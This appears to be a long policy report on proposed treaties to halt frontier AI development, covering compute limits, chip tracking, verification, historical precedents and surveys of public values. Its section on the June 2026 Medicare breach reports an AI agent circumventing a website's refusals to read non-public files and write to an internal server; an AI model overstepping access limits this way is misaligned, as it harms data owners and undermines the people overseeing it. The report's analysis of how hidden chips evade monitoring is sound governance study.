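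The proposals set different limits on computation. Scher and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest 10²⁵, and two other proposals suggest 10²⁷. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because one that turned out to be too high might be impossible to correct.

### How the chip limit backs up the training limit

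A limit on training would be hard to enforce if people could train models in secret, so the Scher draft would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that suits AI training. Scher and colleagues assume that real training achieves half of that. Sixteen chips together then manage:

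*16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second*

At that speed, 10²⁴ operations take about 63 million seconds, or two years. Larger groups get there much sooner.

| H100s | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ | When authorities should have found all groups this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| **100** | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
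| **1,000** | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| **10,000** | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |

Someone who stayed within the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would thus need two years to train one banned model. The limit gives less protection against the retraining of older models. Retraining them is illegal above 10²³ operations, which 16 chips can perform in 73 days, and anyone can download the weights of many older models.

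The timetable leaves another gap. Article V of the draft gives countries 120 days to register every group above the chip limit, but an appendix allows two years to find groups of 16 to 100 chips. The owner of 99 hidden chips could finish a banned run in about four months, well before the two years are up. The draft also forbids linking small groups, to deter anyone from spreading a run across several of them.

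### Why better algorithms weaken both limits

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ operations when the treaty begins and progress continues at this rate, training an equally capable model three years later would take about 3.7 × 10²².

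| Years later | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s | Chip limit that would keep the delay at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10²⁴ | 731 days | 16 |
| **1** | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days | 5.3 |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| **3** | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |

After three years, even a single H100 would exceed the limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

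Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, lowering it whenever a model matches the previous best results with less computation. In the Scher draft, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately for thirty days, after which either the United States or China can veto the change. Lowering the limits helps, but each reduction brings more ordinary computers under the treaty, and eventually governments would have to monitor people's homes.

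Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, helps people train them at scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. They could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as medical diagnosis. That boundary would be hard to enforce, because a faster way to train a medical model may also work for a general one.

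### Inspections and breaches

Each member would register the location, type and number of its chips and update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, but inspectors would have continuous access. Members would track new chips from the factory to a monitored building and could not sell them to countries outside the treaty.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China would form the executive council, and both would have to agree to its decisions. Either government could therefore block a challenge inspection of its own territory, which would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem by requiring a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection. The proposal partly makes up for the veto by relying on both countries' intelligence services.

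A member under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. If those measures failed, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, even in a country that had never joined. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues explicitly include the use of force because they think clear consequences deter cheating. That may be true for a small country, but a strike on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Those two governments could therefore do little to enforce the treaty against each other beyond imposing sanctions and threatening to resume the AI race.

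### Finding hidden chips

Inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones and monitor what known chips do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail.

| Method | How ready it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Production and sales records** | In use | Smuggled chips, and often the building where an owner keeps them |
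| **Satellite images and power records** | In use | Small sites, and large ones that look like other industry |
| **On-site inspection** | In use | Sites that nobody has reported |
| **Devices on chips** | Years from resisting a determined government | Older chips, and chips at unknown sites |
| **Logs and repeat runs of declared work** | In development | Work on undeclared chips |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | In use, but informants need better protection | Small, loyal teams |

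New chips are the easiest to track because few companies supply them. ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory they need. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If about 10,000 of those were in a single secret data centre and each was as fast as an H100, they could complete a banned training run in about a day.

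Satellites can help find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers, which look odd on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but satellites become reliable only at about 600 times the draft's chip limit. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government actively hid it.

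Power records have similar limits. A data centre draws electricity steadily all day, but so do aluminium smelters and paper mills. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter to confirm that it has not been converted into a data centre.

### Watching known chips

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, but they also need to know what the chips are doing. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared job and check whether the result matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record evidence of what a group of chips has done, but it does not cover undeclared chips.

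Devices on the chips could eventually replace some inspectors by reporting a chip's location, blocking forbidden work or switching the chip off when its licence runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds them feasible in principle but unevenly developed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to resist covert tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop.

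One of the simpler ideas is to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, although a slow one proves little. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that this method is less established than on-site inspection but, unlike inspection, is not invasive. Governments could first try such methods on American chip exports and later use them for a treaty, though China might be slow to trust tools that the United States had developed to restrict it.

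Checking what existing models do is harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these checks less urgent because models did not yet seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have since done a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so a treaty signed now would need these checks from the start.

Verifying the research ban depends mostly on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and notice if a group suddenly disappeared from public work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors could examine training data for signs of forbidden methods. But people could still develop a new algorithm in a small secret data centre and use it there.

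### How a treaty would loosen or end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and finds that none specifies the conditions under which it would end. Most state only how long they last or how a member can leave. An AI treaty needs to specify those conditions, because a permanent limit could deny people the benefits of AI that had become safe.

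Finke compares several possible conditions for ending the treaty. A fixed end date is easy to check but is unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, because the models in use would be less powerful than those the treaty prevented. Someone who wanted to prolong the treaty could also cause an accident on purpose.

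Technical tests can mislead too. In one trial, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke therefore suggests that the treaty run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This avoids guessing now what will count as safe, but it favours any government that wants to race, which could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension.

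Members could also leave early after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. The Scher draft has no end date and requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its larger groups of chips.

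Governments would find Finke's terms easier to accept, but a country that kept 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations about a day after leaving the treaty. The Scher draft would prevent this if the country gave up its chips before leaving, as the draft requires, but a government that leaves because it thinks its survival is at stake is unlikely to do so. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, which would let the United States and China permanently switch off each other's chips, but they leave it out of the draft.

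### The case against a halt

A halt would deprive the world of any discoveries that stronger models might make. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and the end of the American lead. They argue that people could still use today's models, and that no other industry would be allowed to run a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. This argument is convincing if the risk is anywhere near 10 percent. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand and expects new models to cure diseases could reasonably reject the treaty.

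Some critics would prefer a short pause in which AI models do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that models able to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust.

The treaty would also concentrate power in two governments, which could decide what everyone else may train, track researchers and amend the treaty without other members' consent. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence, and that narrow powers and openness could limit abuse. They are right that having no treaty could be worse, but this does not explain why other countries should have no vote. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, required a two-thirds majority to tighten its limits.

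Inspections could expose trade and military secrets. The Scher draft forbids inspectors to take data away and allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, but a government would most likely hide a forbidden project at those same sites. Scher and colleagues also want chips in fewer places, partly so that other countries can disable them after a breach. The register of chips would therefore also be a list of targets, which is what Soviet leaders feared inspectors would produce in 1946.

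Proponents of a treaty concede that a secret project might succeed despite all these checks. They argue, however, that a large one would need many workers and traceable chips, and that some of the workers would be frightened enough to report it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason for caution, since its size did not expose it for well over a decade.

Governments also don't agree that the danger justifies such measures. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop development, but expect leaders to act once they understand the risk. Belfield answered a similar objection to an IAEA for AI by arguing that governments already saw frontier AI as a security threat and that testing would supply more evidence. Mythos later helped bring the United States and China into talks, but mainly because of its ability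 to carry out cyberattacks. A government may fear that ability in a rival and still want it for itself. The case for a halt depends instead on fear of an AI that nobody controls.

Scher and colleagues suggest building up to a treaty in stages. Governments would first issue joint declarations, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, before negotiating limits. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. Advance notice of training runs would be a sensible next request because it would reveal less than an inspection and let each side check the other's reports against its own intelligence.

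## How far the precedents carry over to AI

Supporters of an AI treaty usually defend it with history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the proposed halt on frontier development, and MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents nuclear treaties and technology bans as evidence that governments have taken similar steps before. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rival countries have restrained dangerous technologies before.
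2. They did so under certain conditions.
3. Those conditions hold for AI, or governments can create them.
4. An agreement on AI is therefore possible.

The precedents support only the modest conclusion that an AI agreement is possible, which few people dispute. A government deciding whether to give up a lead in AI also needs to know how likely its rivals are to comply.

### What treaties have achieved

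The first premise is true. The superpowers did stop testing bombs in the atmosphere, for example. But a few successes don't show how often treaties work. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to find out in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. One of the researchers told Nautilus that only about 82 of the studies reported enough detail for the team to combine their results. The team analysed 53 treaties in the end.

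The studies measured different things, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the effect divided by its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty. If a treaty appeared to cut child labour by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, the result would score 2, which is about the level at which researchers stop attributing a result to chance.

Trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to more child labour. They suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face no penalty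 for ignoring them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, was associated with less child labour.

Outside trade and finance, the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for AI because governments' agreements so far rely mostly on transparency, such as the questionnaires under the Hiroshima code. Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to achieve less, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text to satisfy everyone.

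These averages have limits. A Z-statistic partly reflects how much data a study had, so a small effect in a large study can score as high as a large effect in a small one. Researchers cannot easily measure the bombs that countries did not build, and when nearly every country joins a treaty, they have few outsiders to compare with the members. Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties among more than two countries, so they left out the American-Soviet missile treaties, the closest parallel to a deal between Washington and Beijing. A good treaty can also do better than the average. For example, inspectors confirmed that Russia and the United States had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons.

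Anyone who cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for AI is citing an exception and needs to explain why AI would be another. If enforcement makes the difference, they also need to explain who would enforce a treaty against the United States or China.

### Failures that rarely make the list

Writers looking for precedents tend to focus on the agreements that worked, but *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, also describes two failures.

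The American government tried for years to control exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The knowledge and the software spread anyway, and the constitutional protection of free speech put the controls' legal basis in doubt. The controls also did lasting damage, because companies had made deliberately weakened versions for export, and in 2023 researchers found related flaws in a radio standard that public safety organisations use in many countries.

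The other failure involved biologists, whose voluntary pause in the 1970s is often cited as a precedent. After the gene-editing technique CRISPR appeared, scientists called for a similar pause on making heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had done it anyway. He had broken Chinese rules and later went to prison, but other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it.

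Vermeer concludes that the right precedent depends on what kind of AI governments are trying to control. If the AI needs costly equipment that inspectors can find, nuclear controls may be a guide. Frontier AI fits that description while a company is training it. Once the company publishes the weights, controlling the model is much more like controlling encryption software.

### A treaty from the 2020s

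Most of the famous precedents come from the Cold War or the years just after it, so the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is a better guide to what governments can negotiate now. Governments decided to write it in December 2021, after COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and adopted it in May 2025. The United States is not taking part, and nobody has direct power to enforce it.

No country can sign or ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement yet, because governments left out an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs and must finish it first. In July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, while developing countries feared that they would hand over the data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines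 made from it. In November negotiators were aiming to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they meet that date, the annex will be finished almost five and a half years after governments decided to negotiate the agreement.

The pandemic agreement shows that governments can still adopt a global treaty when relations between the great powers are poor. But while a pandemic treaty can do some good without the United States, an AI treaty could do very little without the country that has most of the computing power. In both negotiations, developing countries want a fair share of the technology in return for their cooperation. Five years of talks would also be very slow for AI, given that ChatGPT did not exist when the pandemic talks began.

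### Six conditions

The second and third premises depend on what the successful agreements had in common. Six conditions recur in their histories. An "affordable substitute" here means anything that let countries give up the dangerous activity cheaply, such as a replacement chemical or another weapon.

| | Agreed danger | Few actors | Visible activity | Affordable substitute | Penalty for staying out | Existing institution | Result |
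|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Failed |
| **Partial Test Ban, 1963** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Superpowers kept it, apart from leaks |
| **Smallpox campaign, from 1966** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Disease eradicated |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Nine nuclear powers, not 25 |
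| **Biological weapons ban, 1972** | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| **Nuclear accident notification, 1986** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | In force within six months |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 99 percent phased out |
| **Chemical weapons ban, 1993** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Declared stocks destroyed, some cheating |
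| **Kyoto Protocol, 1997** | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Little effect |
| **Frontier AI, 2026** | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No binding limits |

The Baruch Plan failed even though it had the two conditions people most often cite in favour of an AI deal, agreement on the danger and a small number of actors. Several agreements succeeded without a penalty for outsiders. In all the successes, other countries could at least partly see the activity, and either the loss from stopping it was tolerable or the agreement did not require anyone to stop. Each of the three disappointments lacked at least one of these conditions. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only nine cases, several entries in the table are debatable, and anyone filling it in already knows how each case ended.

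The entries for AI need more explanation.

**Countries partly agree on the dangers of AI.** The United States and China both fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, but experts and governments still disagree about the risk of losing control of AI. Vermeer noted in 2024 that planners could describe a nuclear war in detail, down to the number of weapons, while accounts of an AI catastrophe were much vaguer. Recent incidents have made parts of those accounts more concrete.

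For now, AI meets the condition of having **few actors**, since a handful of companies in two countries build frontier models. This could change, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to match an older model.

**AI development is only partly visible.** Satellites can spot a very large data centre but not a small one, and they cannot show what the chips are doing.

**Stronger AI models have no affordable substitute.** DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell the replacements. A company that stops developing stronger models can keep selling its present ones, but it has no safer product that would do what the next model was meant to do. Its heavy investment would also be wasted. One industry forecast put investment by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026.

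Countries face no penalty for staying out of an AI safety agreement. Those that control the supply of advanced chips could create one, though it would be much weaker against the United States and China.

The precedent of relying on an existing institution partly carries over to AI. The safety institutes have technical skill and the UN's scientific panel has broad membership, but neither can draft a treaty or carry out inspections.

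The third premise allows for governments creating whatever is missing. They could set up an institution by agreement, as they did for chemical weapons, and better monitoring depends partly on money and engineering. But negotiation cannot produce a substitute, which would require research into how to make very capable models safe. Nobody knows how long that research would take. Incident reporting and joint testing don't need a substitute because they don't require anyone to stop.

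### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Nuclear history supplies more of the precedents than any other field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Chips also lack the radiation that helps inspectors detect nuclear material, and AI models can be copied and downloaded, unlike warheads. Hiroshima left little doubt about what the bomb could do, and there has been no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers.

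Some of the differences favour AI agreements. Uranium ore lies in many countries, while a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In a work reviewed by Hatz, Baker (2023) argued that checking an AI agreement might become no harder than checking past nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments prepared the methods in time.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because people can learn from past mistakes and old proposals can encourage them to consider bold new ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies infiltrated the wartime bomb project. He concluded that AI developers should not plan to leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be too close behind to allow much time. Ding found that the United States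 could share complex nuclear safety technology with a rival only when there was considerable trust, since explaining it risked exposing secrets. American and Chinese officials who want to compare methods of testing AI will face the same difficulty.

This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that countries would accept similar agreements on AI. An old treaty can suggest that inspectors should count chips, but it cannot show that China would let them in. The history is rather discouraging on that question. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The American government still believes it can stay ahead in AI, so it has less reason to accept a shared limit than it had in 1968.

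### A wartime coalition

MIRI thinks the nuclear treaties are a poor analogy for its proposed halt to superintelligence development, because they mostly stopped a weapon from spreading after somebody had built it. It prefers to compare the halt to a military alliance between enemies who face a worse threat. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with Stalin as soon as Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. MIRI argues that if superintelligence is at least as dangerous as the Nazis were, the United States and China should be able to cooperate too.

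The comparison with the Second World War explains why countries might accept enormous costs. At the war's peak, the United States spent more than 40 percent of its GDP on it. By the same comparison, countries would not need friendship or shared values to cooperate, as long as both sides saw the same threat.

MIRI concedes that a critic could deny that the threat from AI is clear, external or possible to defeat. The most serious objection is that the threat is not external. When Stalin joined Britain in 1941, Hitler's armies were already in the Soviet Union. In 1939, he had chosen a pact with Hitler over an alliance with Britain and France because it seemed to offer him more. Governments see superintelligence as something they might own, so their position is closer to Stalin's in 1939 than in 1941. A coalition member that secretly kept working on AI would hope to gain a decisive advantage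 over its partners, and it might not believe in the danger until the system was out of control.

Duration is another problem, because MIRI expects that a halt might have to last for decades. The longest alliance on its list, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years by MIRI's dates, and most of the others ended within six. They usually broke up when the enemy was beaten, but an AI coalition would have to hold together while the temptation to build the technology remained.

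The smallpox campaign may be a closer parallel, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against a virus that threatened both. But eradicating smallpox did not require the Soviet government to stop developing the virus as a weapon, whereas an AI halt would require governments to give up that kind of program.

### Would a disaster bring agreement?

If governments do not yet fear AI enough, an accident might change their minds. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, argue that rapid progress may require a crisis. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it sees no reason to bind them by treaty, and China will not let outsiders examine its models' weights. A crisis could briefly weaken these objections by making it too damaging to do nothing.

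Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007-08. It hit all the major economies at once, and people understood how it was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board to watch for future dangers, and agreed on Basel III, a stricter set of rules for how much capital banks must hold.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 had less effect. A malicious program infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It encrypted hospital files in Britain, and the attackers demanded a ransom to unlock them. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the job of responding.

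Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but they advise governments to prepare for one by drafting treaty texts and giving safety institutes emergency powers. That advice is sensible even if their main claim is wrong, and the main claim is less convincing. Finance is one of the two fields in which Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties generally work, so the financial crisis may be a poor guide to arms or AI. Governments also agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica, and nuclear weapons out of orbit, before any disaster had happened in either place. An AI disaster might not unite governments either. If a Chinese model crippled American hospitals, Congress would be more likely to demand retaliation than a treaty. If people lost control of an AI system, an accident bad enough to convince everyone might also leave them unable to respond.

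The Option Space, a blog on AI and international relations, compared nuclear accidents, damage to the ozone layer and recent pandemics to see when a warning leads to an agreement. It found five conditions that help: an institution ready to act, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with aligned interests, and an existing solution. Chernobyl met all five. COVID-19 followed warnings from SARS and Ebola, and a health organisation was ready to respond. But the United States and China argued over where the virus came from, and rich countries bought up the vaccines.

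### The Medicare breach

A small test of these conditions came on 18 June 2026, when an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing how well the agent could research spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that when the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions, read files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server. The files it read held overall statistics and internal file names, and investigators have found no sign that it saw patients' records. Three other Australian health and crime data systems may also have been affected.

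OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' behaviour. It told the Australian government 30 days later by emailing a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. The agency that received the email took five more days to inform Australia's cyber defence agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Government emails and texts later revealed delays in Canberra too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

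| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Medicare breach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Institution ready to act** | The IAEA had lawyers, experts and Soviet membership | No international body had a duty to investigate |
| **Clear cause** | Fallout led back to a Soviet reactor | Clear, but only after OpenAI reported it |
| **Harm across borders** | Contamination in much of Europe | An American company's agent did slight harm in one country |
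| **Shared interests** | Neighbours wanted warnings and Moscow wanted to repair its reputation | Australia wants faster warnings, but Washington opposes global rules |
| **Existing solution** | Voluntary guidelines that negotiators could turn into treaties | Nuclear notification rules to copy, but no agreed text for AI |

*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach while at the UN General Assembly in New York, on the day that leading AI companies warned the Security Council about the dangers of their technology. He complained to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his government set up a task force to find out whether the company had broken Australian law and whether the law was adequate. Although he had an international audience, this was a domestic response to a foreign company's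 accident. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel that week, but not because of the breach, since the United States had proposed the channel four days before Albanese spoke.

The five conditions correctly predict that no treaty would follow the breach, but the agent did so little harm that anyone would have predicted the same. The breach is more useful as evidence about the second condition. Sweden's instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout within two days, without relying on Moscow to disclose the accident. Australia's systems did not detect the agent, and its government would probably still not know about the breach if OpenAI had said nothing. After a more serious accident, a company would have a stronger motive to keep quiet, and other countries might be unable to prove where the attack had come from.

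Small warnings can still be useful later. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led American power companies to inspect one another's plants, and nuclear operators around the world copied them after Chernobyl. The Australian task force could similarly lead to a law requiring AI companies to report such a breach within days, which would give negotiators a tested rule to start from after a worse breach.

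## Whether countries share the values AI should follow

A rule about reporting breaches requires so little moral agreement that Australia, China and the United States could all adopt one while disagreeing about religion, free speech and the family. But developers also have to decide how a model answers a question about God or a banned protest, and armies have to decide how much killing to leave to machines. The texts that governments sign are poor evidence of whether countries agree on such matters, and surveys and binding laws are better. In the surveys, most disagreement is between people in the same country, but the laws differ sharply between countries.

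### Forty million choices about a crash

The best-known study of the subject uses an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. In the game, the brakes of a driverless car fail, and the player decides whom it kills. For example, the car might hit three elderly people crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill the child inside. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories.

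Players in most of the world preferred to save people rather than animals, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. Countries' average preferences fell into three clusters. The Western cluster covered North America and much of Europe, the Eastern included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern included Latin America and France. Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a stronger one and were less inclined to put people before pets.

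The players chose to take part, and many were young men, so they did not represent their countries. Even if a preference is widespread, that does not settle what the rule should be. In 2017 a German government commission had already decided that cars must never choose between people by age, which contradicts one of the three strongest preferences in the game.

### What people want from a chatbot

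Newer studies use questions that people actually ask AI. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants described how a chatbot should behave, then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. Many of the conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion. At the start of each conversation, participants rated answers from up to four models.

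Some models ranked higher in some regions than in others. One rose seven places among Africans, and another fell seven places among Asians. Some of this may be chance, because rankings based on any 100 participants varied a lot. The more robust finding is that, in a sample of Americans chosen to resemble the census, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45 percent of the time when shown beside three others. Chance would give 25 percent, so it was popular, but people usually preferred another model. People also disagreed when they asked the same thing. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists, and such groups still rated the answers differently.

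Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, re-examined the 1,500 written descriptions. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the model to present every side and let them decide, some wanted facts that they thought "political correctness" was hiding, and some wanted claims backed by experts, an approach that will disappoint users who distrust those experts.

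Other requests contradicted each other. Of the people who mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent did not. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65 percent wanted them, while 23 percent objected, often calling them censorship. These percentages are approximate because two people who independently sorted the same answers agreed only moderately.

The largest of these studies, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), compares people directly with models. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that matched each country's population by age, sex, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers generated answers with AI models and chose some that reflected traditional and religious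 values and others that reflected secular ones. In the paper's example, a user who has suffered a loss might want comfort from faith or prefer to hear that healing takes time. A second set of answers contrasted individual self-expression with economic and physical security.

In all five countries, people's choices spread across every combination of these values, but when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. That combination matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. The models' answers leaned this way less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Religious Americans and religious Indians may therefore have the same complaint about AI, although they live under different governments.

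The models could produce other answers if asked. When Zhang and colleagues generated four answers to a request separately, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time. When they told a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, that rose to 60 percent. This matters because developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people can choose only from the answers they are shown. The team then released Community Alignment so that developers could train models on a wider range of preferences. It contains more than 233,000 choices between deliberately varied answers, but doesn't cover China or any African country.

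### Polls on risk, rules and human control

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven, and highest in China, Britain and the United States. Respondents also compared pairs of imaginary proposals. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally, so they could measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

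| | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brazil** | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| **China** | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| **Germany** | Safety | Governments | International |
| **India** | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| **South Africa** | Safety | No clear preference | International |
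| **United Kingdom** | Safety | Governments | International |
| **United States** | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. The other two differences were about a quarter as large. Chinese respondents also favored safety, but that result could have been due to chance.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policies are often out of line with what citizens want. They have a good case about the United States, where the public preferred safety and government authority while the government has emphasised innovation and relied largely on companies. But respondents did not have to accept a weaker AI model or a smaller economy in return for safety, and few people will vote against protection from harm. The last column is less encouraging for a treaty, because the publics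 of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, were the only ones that did not prefer international rules, even though China's government regularly calls for them.

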